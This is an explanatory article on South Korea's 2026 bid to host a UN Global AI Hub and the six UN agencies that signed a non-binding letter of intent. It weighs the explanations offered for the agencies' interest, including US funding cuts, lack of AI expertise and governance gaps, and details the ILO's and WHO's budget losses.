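# Why UN agencies turned to South Korea for an AI hub in 2026

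## What did South Korea and the six UN agencies agree in March 2026?

On 17 March 2026, in Geneva, a South Korean vice minister and representatives of six United Nations agencies signed a letter of intent stating that they were willing to cooperate on setting up the Global AI Hub in South Korea. The six agencies were the World Food Programme (WFP), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The hub, which the press often calls the UN AI Hub, is a planned platform where UN agencies would work together on artificial intelligence. South Korea proposed it in early 2026 and wants to host it.

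Commentators have since attributed the agencies' interest to the US withdrawal from 66 international bodies and the budget crisis around it, to a lack of AI expertise inside the agencies, and to a gap in the international governance of AI while the United States and China compete. The agencies agreed to less than some of the Korean coverage implied, so there is less to explain.

### The six signatories

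The UN is a family of organisations, and most of them have their own head, budget and governing body. The ILO, the ITU and the WHO each rest on a treaty of their own. The IOM began outside the UN in 1951 and joined the UN system only in 2016. The WFP and UNDP are programmes under the General Assembly, though each has its own executive board. None of the six can commit another, so a government that wants several of them under one roof has to persuade them one at a time. (The news site Diplomacy Beyond, in Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026), describes the agencies as signing "on behalf of the UN". That is loose: each could sign only for itself.)

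Each agency has some reason to care about AI. Most of the connections below come from *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), which the news site Breeze in Busan published shortly after the signing.

- The ILO sets labour standards and brings governments, employers and unions to one table. Automation changes which jobs exist, who loses them and what retraining people need.
- The IOM helps governments manage migration and assists migrants and displaced people. It depends on identity records and on data that cross borders.
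- The ITU coordinates the use of radio frequencies and sets technical standards for telecommunications. It also runs AI for Good, a programme with a yearly summit, and Scarabino (2026), in *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026*, describes a central portal to AI activities and expertise across the UN system. The ITU's head put the stakes in terms of inequality in ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026), warning that "unchecked AI divides" could turn into "AI-driven inequalities".
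- The WHO issues health guidance and coordinates the response to epidemics. Health ministries need to know which AI tools are safe enough to let into hospitals.
- The WFP delivers food in wars and disasters, which is largely a problem of logistics, and it has a strategy for using AI in that work.
- UNDP helps governments in poorer countries build up their administrations, and those governments now want help in adopting AI. UNDP already has a part in a separate project with a confusingly similar name, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, where companies work with African partners, as UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* describes.

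Nobody had turned these areas of possible work into a programme by the end of March. Breeze in Busan called the lack of named projects perhaps the most urgent weakness of the Korean plan.

### From task force to signature

The idea began earlier in South Korea's governing party, but the public steps took two weeks. On 10 March, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok convened the first meeting of a cross-government task force. MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues across UN* (2026) summarises a statement from his office, which said the task force was to lead the creation of a new platform for coordinating AI matters among UN agencies and to host its headquarters. Kim became head of the bid committee the same week.

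He left for the United States on 12 March. Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), an agency report from that morning, gives his plan for the week. In Washington he hoped to see Vice President JD Vance, with tariffs and a US$350 billion Korean investment commitment also on the agenda. He planned to visit UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the children's agency UNICEF and UNDP in New York, then the WHO, the ILO and the IOM in Geneva. UNICEF did not sign in March despite being on the itinerary, and the ITU and the WFP signed although the report mentioned no visit to either.

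Before the ceremony in Geneva, Kim met separately with the heads of the ILO (Gilbert Houngbo), the IOM (Amy Pope) and the WHO (Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus). According to Kim's office, which had good reason to report a warm reception, all three expressed support and agreed to stay in close touch about the details. Ryu Je-myung, second vice minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), then signed for South Korea while the prime minister looked on. Cha Ji-ho, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party, and Kim Woo-chang, the president's secretary for AI policy, also attended.

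The next day the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, asked for a phone call. Switzerland had an interest in the hub because four of the six signatories have their headquarters in Geneva. During the twenty-minute call, Kim described the hub as an international programme for advancing discussion of AI technology, rules and education, and Parmelin said he hoped to keep talking about it.

On 10 March Kim's office said the government wanted to host the headquarters of a body that would coordinate AI work across the UN. By 12 March the press was describing a platform to bring UN bodies together with South Korean companies and ministries. On 18 March Kim used milder wording in a telephone call with the Swiss president, describing a programme for discussion, perhaps out of tact towards the country that hosts the UN in Geneva. A headquarters, a platform and a discussion programme would need very different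 funding, staffing and legislation, and the government had not publicly settled on one.

The government's Global AI Hub Attraction Committee, as Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026) calls it, met in Seoul on 24 March, and Kim Woo-chang reported on progress and future plans. The committee's name suggests that the government was still trying to attract the hub a week after the signing.

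### One letter, seven parties

Press accounts disagree on whether the parties signed one letter or several. Asia Business Daily writes of "letters of intent" with six organisations, which would suggest six bilateral papers. Most others describe a single letter. Diplomacy Beyond, which gives the fullest account, refers to "the document" and names one Korean signatory. Gokce's (2026) report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies*, attributes the news of a single letter to the prime minister's office. A Korea Herald story, which survives as a repost in ANKASAM's *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president*, also describes one letter.

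The plural probably comes from translation. Korean nouns need no plural ending, so the word for a letter of intent in a Korean report such as ETNews' *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) can mean one letter or six. Asia Business Daily's English version carries a notice that it was translated with the help of AI, and the same newspaper uses the singular in *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026). The best reading is one letter with seven parties, South Korea and the six agencies.

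Reports of the agreement are consistent on a single operative point, that the parties are willing to cooperate on establishing a Global AI Hub in South Korea. Broader descriptions, of shared AI infrastructure and joint projects or of a hub that helps make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, come from the Korean government's account of its own aims and are not evidence that the WHO or the WFP agreed to those aims.

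### What the letter binds anyone to

South Korea and the six UN agencies agreed to very little. A letter of intent normally creates no duty to fund or build anything, and Diplomacy Beyond reports that this one is not binding, so an agency such as the ILO could still withdraw. It also reports that the agencies said they were willing to engage further, but left governance, structure and funding to later negotiations with the government.

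A host-country agreement (also called a headquarters agreement) would bind the parties. This is a treaty between a state and an international body that sits on its territory. It usually gives the body legal personality, so that it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. It protects the body's premises and files from search and its officials from prosecution for what they do in their work. It also covers taxes, visas for foreign staff and their families, and often what the host will provide, such as a building. Without these terms, local courts and whichever government is in power could interfere with the body's work.

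South Korea has already set up a headquarters for one large international institution, the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. The fund's board chose Songdo, a planned district of the city of Incheon, over five rival bids in October 2012. South Korea and the fund signed a headquarters agreement in June 2013, and the secretariat opened in Songdo that December. Breeze in Busan treats that agreement as the template for the hub because it settled the fund's legal status, the treatment of its officials, its independence and the host's obligations. Other bodies have since set up in Songdo, and Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* counts 15 international organisations there.

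The Green Climate Fund precedent shows that South Korean ministries know how to bring an international body to the country. It is a weaker guide to whether the hub will follow the same course, because the fund already existed when Songdo bid to host it. States had agreed to create the fund at the 2010 UN climate conference, and its board ran a competition to choose the host. In March 2026 the hub had no founding decision by UN member states and no board of its own. South Korea had proposed the hub, hoping to host it, and was looking for members.

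Breeze in Busan nonetheless argues that the letter was more than ceremonial. Before March, no outside body had endorsed the Korean plan. Once six agencies had signed, however cautiously, ministries in Seoul had good reason to start drafting laws and budgets, and a failure to do so would be visible abroad. This argument has some merit, and the committee meeting of 24 March is consistent with it. But almost all the pressure falls on South Korea. Its prime minister had publicly tied his reputation to the project, while the agencies had made no promise that would require money or posts or reduce their independence. Their signatures alone are therefore poor evidence of how much any of the six wanted or needed a hub.

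### Dues and gifts

Much of the later argument about the agencies' motives depends on the two kinds of funding that UN bodies receive. Assessed contributions are membership dues, which a state owes under an agreed scale. Voluntary contributions are gifts, so the donor chooses the amount, often earmarks it for one purpose, and can stop giving at any time.

Suppose an organisation has a core budget of $100 million a year, funded entirely by members' dues. State A owes 22 per cent, or $22 million, and State B owes 3 per cent, or $3 million. Members also give another $100 million in voluntary money, including $40 million from State A for a vaccination programme.

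Suppose State A stops all its payments. The vaccination programme loses its $40 million, and State A has ordinarily broken no obligation by withholding that money. But it still owes its $22 million in dues, and the unpaid sums accumulate as debt. In the UN proper, a state whose arrears reach two years' worth of dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. If State A leaves the organisation, it owes no dues for later years, and the remaining members can either shrink the core budget to $78 million or each pay more to cover the gap. Covering it would multiply every remaining bill by 100/78, so State B would owe about $3.85 million instead of $3 million. Either way, the organisation has to replace or do without $62 million of its $200 million.

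The six agencies rely on dues and voluntary contributions to different degrees. UNDP and the WFP charge no dues and are funded entirely by voluntary contributions. The ILO, the ITU and the WHO receive both. The IOM charges its members for part of its administrative costs and raises most of the rest of its budget from donors, project by project.

South Korea was already one of those donors. Its partnership programme with the ILO began in 2004 with US$500,000 and had grown to more than US$10 million for the 2024–2026 cycle, according to a Korean labour official in DevelopmentAid's *Republic of Korea scales up support to the International Labour Organization*. Its funding for the hub would also be voluntary rather than set by a scale of dues, so a later government could cut it unless a host-country agreement or other binding contract fixed the amount.

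### What was still undecided

At the end of March, the government had not chosen a city for the hub or opened a competition. In Breeze in Busan's assessment, Songdo was the strongest general candidate, while Busan was suited to narrower work on ports, shipping and disaster response. The government had still not chosen a city when nine international organisations joined it in a vision statement on 21 May, which Digital Today covered in *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*. According to later reports, the choice would come at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

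There was also no budget. The first sum on record came in April, when parliament passed a supplementary budget with 500 million won (a few hundred thousand US dollars) for the hub. According to 박 (2026), in *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*, that money was for choosing a site. The split of running costs between the central government, the host city and the agencies was left for later talks. South Korea and the UN were still negotiating in late May over how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be Korean, Asia Business Daily reported.

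The hub's legal form was the least settled issue. Breeze in Busan wrote that it could become a resident institution, a training platform, a thematic centre, a regional office or a network spread over several sites. If the hub is to be a separate organisation, someone with the authority to create it must do so before it can sign a host-country agreement with South Korea. If it is a cluster of branch offices, each agency keeps its own staff and rules, and South Korea has to agree terms with every one of them.

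## What reasons have commentators, officials and the agencies given?

In March 2026 the Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul daily, ran a column by the commentator Park Tae-woong that gave all three of the usual explanations for the agencies' interest in South Korea: the US withdrawal and the budget crisis, the lack of AI expertise, and the governance gap. The three are compatible, but a newspaper column cannot establish what agency leaders in Geneva, Rome and New York wanted. Korean officials, who held talks with those leaders, have given a longer account.

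### The officials' diagnosis

Asia Business Daily published that account in late May 2026, attributing its information to the presidential office, the government and the governing Democratic Party. According to the article, the UN had been unable to give AI proper attention because its organisations were competing with one another and the United States had suspended funding. The organisations also had no AI experts, so they could not make their own plans. The Korean delegation brought a plan in which the UN would first build a joint AI platform staffed by specialists, and each agency would then apply AI to its own projects.

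According to the officials, the loss of American money left the agencies too preoccupied to think about AI, and South Korea won them over with a plan. The officials also stressed that rival countries had offered far larger contributions. That is hard to reconcile with the simpler explanation that the agencies went looking for Korean money to replace what they had lost, though it suits a government that wants to have won on merit.

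Rivalry between UN agencies may also have been a cause. Several agencies would gain from sharing data, tools and specialists, but each may be wary of a platform that another agency runs. A national government can offer a place that belongs to none of them. If that is what happened, South Korea's main contribution was to bring the agencies together, and a country with less money or weaker technology might have done the same.

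An official in the office of Cha Ji-ho, the member of parliament who led the negotiations, gave the newspaper further reasons. The official said that South Korea treated AI as a basic social good, which fitted the UN's philosophy, and that it had a strong technology industry and the means to pay. The official added that the agencies saw it as a country where they could share data safely without depending on the United States or China. This last reason is closest to Park's third explanation, a governance gap, but it concerns who holds the data rather than who writes the rules.

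The officials knew what the agencies' representatives had told them in private, which no outside commentator did. But they were also describing their own success, about a week before the local elections of 3 June, and that success looks more impressive if the UN seems helpless. The article describes Cha attending rallies for the impeachment of former president Yoon Suk Yeol by day and writing AI strategy at night, and it mentions the plaque of appreciation that President Lee Jae-myung had awarded him in April. The newspaper states the diagnosis in its own voice, without naming any official who made it, and quotes nobody at the UN directly.

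The officials seem to have simplified the story. The article says that Kim Woo-chang, the president's AI policy secretary, proposed that South Korea gather the AI functions of all international organisations in the weeks after an Asia-Pacific summit in autumn 2025. But Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025) reports that the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, had already called on 29 September 2025 for South Korea to host a UN AI headquarters.

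The officials also said that a senior UN official had reportedly told Cha's team that he or she had never seen the UN unite and sign an agreement so fast. If accurate, that would suggest real eagerness. But the newspaper heard the remark from the people it praised, and a non-binding letter is much quicker to clear than a treaty.

### What South Korea hoped to gain

Koo called for a UN headquarters in a speech in September 2025, more than three months before the withdrawal from 66 bodies, so Korea's ambition predated the withdrawal, whatever the agencies' later reasons were. He tied the call to an industrial policy of combining American software with Korean manufacturing, with more than 10 trillion won of investment in the following year and a focus on robots, cars and home appliances.

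The government's AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), dates from February 2026, a month before the signing. It describes AI as a key means of returning the economy to growth and aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The last of its twelve areas of work is a "global AI initiative". The plan also notes that in July 2025 the United States set out measures to strengthen its leadership in AI, while China declared that it would lead on technical standards and multilateral cooperation. Planners in Seoul were therefore watching the rivalry that Park cites. This is evidence of why South Korea wanted the hub, but it does not show whether the ILO or the WFP saw the rivalry in the same way.

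Before foreign audiences, Korean leaders spoke mostly of shared benefits. Lee told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI should help solve international problems, and set out a plan to make South Korea a global AI hub (최, *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안…“글로벌 AI허브 조성”*, 2026). The phrase "global AI hub" is used both for a platform for UN agencies and for the country's standing in AI. On 7 October, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who signed the letter, spoke to foreign ambassadors about sharing the gains from AI with the whole global community (홍, *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 ‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 구축"*, 2026). On 19 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, made a similar case to ministers and vice ministers from some 50 countries, based on climate, health and food (박, *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*, 2026).

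People in South Korea spoke more openly about the commercial benefits. Cha told Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with UN agencies would "create opportunities for Korean AI companies". Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, warned in his July column for ETNews that a hub cut off from Korean industry would probably end up as a diplomatic ornament. He asked the government to give Korean firms a formal route into the hub's public projects, procurement and trials, and separate support for entering the international public market. His own company could benefit from such a route. Kim also wanted South Korea to use the hub to move from adopting technology to leading in setting norms for it.

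The rivalry argument also came up in the local elections. Park Hong-ryul, a candidate in the south-western port of Mokpo, had promised to bring the hub there. Asia Business Daily's *Park Hongryul Pledges to Attract UN AI Hub to Mokpo Region* reports that a speaker at an event for him contrasted a hub with "a frontline in the U.S.-China rivalry". By then the argument was being used to promote a city, and its repetition adds no evidence about the agencies.

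### Commentators who see a different opening

Breeze in Busan's commentary of 28 March argues that South Korea was entering a field where UN bodies were already active. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Geneva remained the working centre for the ITU's AI for Good programme. The commentary says the open question was where to put practical work such as training, demonstration projects and joint work between agencies. It also rejects any Korean claim to neutrality. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and deeply involved in the semiconductor trade, so the most it can credibly promise is that no single power will take over the platform. That is a weaker claim than the one from Cha's office about safety from dependence on either country. Breeze in Busan is a small regional outlet with a local interest in where the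 hub goes, and it argues from public facts, without access to the talks. Its argument still matters because it distinguishes a shortage of rules from a shortage of places to carry them out, a distinction that Park's third explanation can blur.

Kim Eun-ju, who held senior posts at the ITU from 2000 to 2025 and now teaches at a Seoul business school, wrote a column during the agency's plenipotentiary conference in Doha, where member states set its policy and finances. *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (2026) reports that the US delegate opposed a larger ITU role in regulating AI, and that Australia wanted AI for Good, the ITU's main AI programme, to be more transparent and financially sustainable. Kim thinks the ITU should put its core tasks first and that South Korea should act as a bridge when American and Chinese interests collide. The column does not explain why the ITU signed the letter in March,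 the year after Kim left. But it does show that an agency seeking more influence over AI could expect US resistance, and that at least one member state had doubts about the finances of AI for Good.

### What the agencies said

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU Secretary-General, gave the clearest first-hand statement at the launch ceremony in Seoul on 21 May 2026. She warned that divides in AI could turn into inequalities, then called initiatives like the hub "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere". She described a global need and did not mention anything the ITU itself lacked.

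Digital Today reports that her counterparts at the IOM, the ILO, the ITU and UNDP all promised to cooperate using their organisations' full capabilities. (Its English text names Achim Steiner as UNDP's head, but the Korean name beside it is that of his successor, Alexander De Croo.) The promise implies that the agencies had capabilities to contribute, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' description of organisations without a single expert. For the WHO, the main evidence is the support its head expressed in March, according to the Korean prime minister's office.

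The joint vision of 21 May gave the hub three tasks: helping developing countries adopt AI through policy, technical standards and guidelines; setting up ways for organisations and countries to share data, models and examples; and developing and testing tools. The sharing and the tools could well appeal both to an agency short of specialists and to one with plenty of specialists and a mandate to help poor countries.

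Money also came up at the ceremony, but a Korean minister raised the subject. Koo proposed linking the hub to a second AI hub for multilateral development banks, the state-owned lenders that finance development. The agencies would identify needs and test models, and the banks' money would help spread the projects in developing countries. That money would finance projects and would not by itself repair the core budget of the WHO or the ILO.

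In these statements, no agency head cites lost funding or a lack of expertise as a motive. Korean officials and commentators gave those two explanations, which make the agencies look needy.

### Why the silence proves little

An agency head at a launch ceremony has strong reasons to speak of inequality rather than a deficit. Blaming the United States could antagonise a government whose money and votes the agency still needs. Admitting to a lack of experts would invite awkward questions from member states that had paid for AI programmes. The host had also invited its guests to celebrate.

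An agency head's failure to mention money at a ceremony is only weak evidence that the agency did not sign mainly for money. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the agency did or did not. Suppose also that a head who had signed mainly for money would admit it at the ceremony 2 per cent of the time, and that one who had not would never say so. If the head speaks without mentioning money, the observer's estimate that money was the main reason should fall from 50 per cent to 0.98/(0.98 + 1), or about 49.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever an admission is unlikely.

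Korean officials' claims that the UN is weak are also poor evidence, because the officials had reason to make them whether or not they were true. Actions that require the agencies to give something up are more informative: the terms they ask for in negotiations, the staff they are willing to send, and which agencies commit the most.

### What to expect if each explanation is right

If the loss of American money drove the agencies to South Korea, those most exposed to US cuts should have been the keenest, and their interest should have grown after the cuts. In the talks they should press South Korea to pay for salaries, premises and computing. They should also have favoured the highest bidder, unless other conditions outweighed the money. The narrower claim that the US withdrawal from 66 bodies was the cause requires that the six agencies lost something through that decision. That looks doubtful,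 and wider cuts are a more likely cause. The ITU was not on the list, as Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, points out, and the 66 bodies had received less than 3 per cent of US funding for international organisations in 2023, according to an analyst cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026).

If the agencies turned to South Korea because they lacked expertise, those with the fewest AI specialists should be the most enthusiastic, and the ITU, which already runs a large AI programme, should have the least to gain. The agencies should also be asking for engineers on loan, ready-made models and training, and seeking the same help from companies and other governments. The officials' claim that the agencies had no AI experts is false if even one agency had an AI team. It is more plausible that the agencies had too few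 specialists for the work they wanted to do, but this is harder to test because almost any organisation could say the same.

If the agencies wanted to fill a governance gap, the ones that write standards and guidance (the ITU, the ILO and the WHO) should care most, and the WFP, which mainly delivers food, should care least. The hub's work should include making rules that no existing UN forum was making, and governments wary of both Washington and Beijing should support it. A hub devoted to training and software would be evidence against this explanation, even if its founders often spoke of governance.

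The agencies may also have signed simply because South Korea asked and signing required almost nothing of them. Each of the other three explanations has to fit the evidence better than this one. If it is right, the proposal and the timetable should both have come from Seoul, further organisations should have joined easily, and the agencies should hold back staff and money until South Korea pays. It would explain why bodies as different as the ITU and the WFP signed the same letter, even if they had no need in common.

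## Did the US withdrawal and the budget crisis push the agencies?

None of the six agencies is among the 66 international bodies that the United States decided to leave in January 2026, so that withdrawal cannot have cut their budgets directly. But when the ILO and the WHO signed the letter in March, each was missing more than $200 million that it had expected from the United States. The WHO had lost the money through a separate US exit, which President Donald Trump had ordered a year earlier, and the ILO had lost it because the United States stopped paying while remaining a member.

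Commentators who blame "the withdrawal and the budget crisis" are combining two different causes. The budget crisis is the more plausible one, but it isn't a sufficient explanation by itself, because an agency that is laying off staff has as much reason to avoid new ventures as to welcome a rich host.

### The list of 66

Trump signed the memorandum on 7 January 2026. Eleven months earlier he had ordered the State Department to review the international organisations that the United States belonged to and supported. *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (Schaefer, 2026) points out that the review missed its August deadline and left scores of organisations unsure whether they would keep their largest member.

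The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 inside it. Trump's stated reason for withdrawing from all of them is that belonging to or supporting them is contrary to US interests. The White House fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), also cites security, prosperity and sovereignty.

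Kiyotaka Akasaka, a former UN under-secretary-general, went through the list entry by entry in *Unmasking the U.S. Announcement to Withdraw from 66 International Organizations* (2026). He describes the list as padded with small forums and internal UN departments, mostly in fields that Trump had long attacked: climate, gender, human rights and the UN's development goals. AI is not one of those fields. The entries closest to digital policy are two non-UN groups, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

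The memorandum defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". It needed a special definition because many of the 31 bodies are not organisations a state can resign from. For example, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs is part of the UN Secretariat, and the United States funds it through its general UN dues. A member state has no right to withhold the portion of its dues that funds a particular department. The day after the announcement, UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric said that dues to the regular and peacekeeping budgets remained a legal obligation for every member, according to Al Jazeera's *US to withdraw from dozens of UN, international organisations*. Washington can freely end its voluntary grants to a listed body such as UN Women.

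The sums involved were small. Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* compares the list with the State Department's record of spending in 2023. About two-thirds of the 66 do not appear in that record at all, in some cases because their money came through a parent body. Those that do appear received less than 1 per cent of US spending on international organisations. (The figure rises to 4 per cent with the WHO and the cultural agency UNESCO, which the United States had decided to leave separately.)

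Akasaka notes that the ILO, the ITU, the WFP and UNDP are missing from the US withdrawal list. He does not discuss the IOM, but it is also absent from the official text, whose only entry on migration is the Global Forum on Migration and Development, a separate body. The WHO is missing because the United States was already leaving it.

None of the 31 UN bodies on the US withdrawal list of 66 signed in March, though they should have been the first to turn to Seoul if the withdrawal had been the reason. This is partly because South Korea's government chose whom to approach, and the prime minister's published itinerary included none of the listed bodies. Even so, the withdrawal can't directly explain why any of the signatories signed.

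### Could the list have worked indirectly?

One listed body, the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, is connected to the hub because it brings together the heads of UN organisations, including all six signatories, to align their work. If the loss of US support weakened the board, a joint platform elsewhere might have looked more useful. This is conjecture, and the timing does not support it. South Korea's finance minister had called for a UN AI headquarters more than three months before the memorandum, and only ten weeks passed between the memorandum and the letter.

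The US withdrawal more plausibly pushed agencies by making them fear they would be next. Trump wrote in the memorandum that his review of further findings was continuing, and Karsu's *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations* also reports that more bodies remained under review. Schaefer describes the ILO and other large organisations as "in limbo", not knowing whether the United States would stay or pay. Such an agency would want other supporters, and promising to cooperate with South Korea was an easy way to gain one.

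The same fear of a US exit could also have kept an agency away from the hub. The US delegate at the ITU's conference in Doha opposed giving the ITU a larger role in regulating AI, and an agency hoping to stay off the next US withdrawal list would not want to provoke Washington over the subject. South Korea is a US ally, which would have lowered the risk. No agency head has publicly described the hub as insurance against a US exit.

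### Money that stopped before the memorandum

The larger loss came earlier. The Center for Global Development examined the ten international organisations, excluding NATO, that received the most US money in 2023. US funding commitments to them fell from about $11.1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year to $4.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2025, three months before Trump signed the memorandum. This $6.8 billion drop is roughly forty times what the listed bodies received in 2023, though the comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different data sets.

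At the start of 2026, Congress looked set to provide $1.7 billion for the two main State Department accounts for international organisations, down from $2 billion in 2024 but well above the $0.3 billion the administration had requested. But an appropriation only permits the government to spend the money, and an organisation receives nothing until the government pays. The ILO's finances show how wide the gap between appropriation and payment can be.

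### The ILO and unpaid dues

The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the ILO's dues, which Swissinfo puts at around 15 per cent of its total funding. Columbia Gorge News (2026), citing ILO figures, reported that by 24 April 2026, five weeks after the letter, the US had unpaid dues of more than 173 million Swiss francs ($220 million) for 2024 and 2025, with another 84 million francs payable for 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration's Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers* (2026) puts the debt at roughly $300 million by late September.

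Other members were also behind on their dues. IndustriALL, a global federation of trade unions, names China and Germany among them and puts total arrears at more than 260 million francs, about a third of the ILO's two-year budget. The total had reached 368 million francs by July 2026, according to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026). The United States accounted for about 70 per cent of it.

Cancelled grants hurt the agencies sooner than unpaid dues did. Village Voice News (2025) reported that by May 2025 the ILO had lost more than 200 jobs because the United States had reduced its voluntary contributions. Those jobs depended on project money, so they ended with the projects. When dues go unpaid, the organisation can first draw on its cash and hope that the member pays late.

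The ILO spent the following year in that position. It could lose up to 295 posts, about 8 per cent of its workforce, if the United States and others did not pay, according to an internal draft of October 2025 reported in BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025). In November the director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, told the governing body that the crisis was "unprecedented in recent decades" and treated a shortfall of up to 20 per cent in 2026–27 as the more likely scenario, according to The Jakarta Post's *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis* (2025). By June 2026 the feared loss had fallen to about 120 posts. The ILO Staff Union's Section of Former Officials told retired staff that the governing body would meet on 7 September to authorise those cuts, including 70 permanent posts, and that the union was ready to go to court.

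In March 2026, Houngbo did not know whether he faced a temporary cash shortage or a permanently smaller organisation. If the United States paid, most of the problem would be solved.

### The WHO and a permanent loss

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the US to leave the WHO. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice and eight weeks before the letter. The US health department's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* attributes the decision to the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. WHO officials replied that the exit was not complete until the US paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, a debt of $278 million according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The State Department said that it would pay nothing before leaving.

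The WHO's accounts show the two kinds of loss separately. In *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), a report to members, the WHO secretariat judged the outstanding US dues unlikely to arrive and lowered the total it expected from all members for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million, a loss of $261 million. The United States also cancelled grant agreements on which $259 million remained unspent. Of that, $125 million was for the WHO's regular programmes, $100 million for emergencies and most of the rest for polio.

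The two sums are almost equal because the second counts only what was left on agreements already in force. The US health department says that in recent years the US paid an average of about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. Over a longer period, the lost grants are therefore about five times as large as the lost dues.

The US exit caused only part of the WHO's trouble. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, it took in $3.17 billion and spent $3.76 billion on its programmes, using money received in earlier years (WHO's *Audited financial statements 2024* (2025)). The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* reports that revenue in 2025 was only slightly lower, at $3.1 billion, while expenses were $3.4 billion. The secretariat was cutting mainly because it had been drawing on reserves and could no longer expect its largest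 donor to refill them.

The WHO adopted a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, which covers its regular programmes but not emergencies. This is about 15 per cent less than the $4.97 billion approved for 2024–25. *Programme budget 2026–2027* (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2025) gives the reduction as 21 per cent because it compares the budget with a proposal of $5.3 billion that never took effect. Members also agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent (WHO, 2025), so the WHO still had other supporters.

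Staff numbers fell faster than the budget. The WHO had 9,401 regular staff in January 2025 and 8,569 that December, and expected to have 7,283 by the end of June 2026 (Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts*). Headquarters was to shrink by 29 per cent. An earlier projection put the net loss at 2,371 posts, 1,089 through retirement and other natural departures and 1,282 through abolition (Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting Up to 28% of Staff by June 2026*). The WHO was still making these cuts when its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met the Korean prime minister. A month before that meeting, he had called 2025 "one of the most difficult years" in the agency's history (Mishra, 2026, *Global health systems ‘at risk’ as funding cuts bite, warns WHO*).

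The US share of WHO dues was also 22 per cent, as a WHO paper on the scale of contributions confirms, and GMA News puts its share of all WHO funding at around 18 per cent. Side by side, the losses of the two agencies look like this:

| Agency | US share before the cuts | Unpaid US dues | Cancelled US grants | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 22% of dues, about 15% of all funding | CHF 173m for 2024–25, plus CHF 84m for 2026 | Enough to end more than 200 jobs | Shortfall of up to 20% forecast for 2026–27 | More than 200 jobs lost by May 2025; about 120 further posts at risk in 2026 |
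| WHO | 22% of dues, about 18% of all funding | $261m written off for 2024–25 | $259m unspent when cancelled | Base budget down about 15% from 2024–25 to 2026–27 | Down 23% from January 2025 to June 2026 (projected) |

The WFP, the IOM and UNDP were probably more exposed than the ILO because they depend far more on voluntary money. Swissinfo reported in 2025 that Houngbo thought US decisions had hurt the ILO less than humanitarian bodies, a group that includes the WFP and much of the IOM's work. His remark is second-hand evidence about other agencies' budgets, but he had no obvious reason to play down his own agency's losses. The Center for Global Development's figure for the ten largest recipients also suggests this, though it is a combined total and doesn't show what any one agency lost.

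### UN80 and the search for cheaper offices

The agencies were also under pressure to reorganise. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a reform drive called UN80 in March 2025, the year the UN turned 80. It aims to find savings, review the thousands of tasks that member states have given the UN, and consider structural changes such as mergers. One way to save is to move posts out of New York and Geneva, two of the world's most expensive cities.

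Guterres has direct authority over the UN Secretariat, but he cannot order independent agencies such as the ILO, the ITU or the WHO to move staff. But they had the same incentive. In May 2025 Houngbo told reporters that the ILO might relocate some of its operations, linking the idea to the wider talks on reform. He also said the ILO could rent out two or three floors of its Geneva headquarters.

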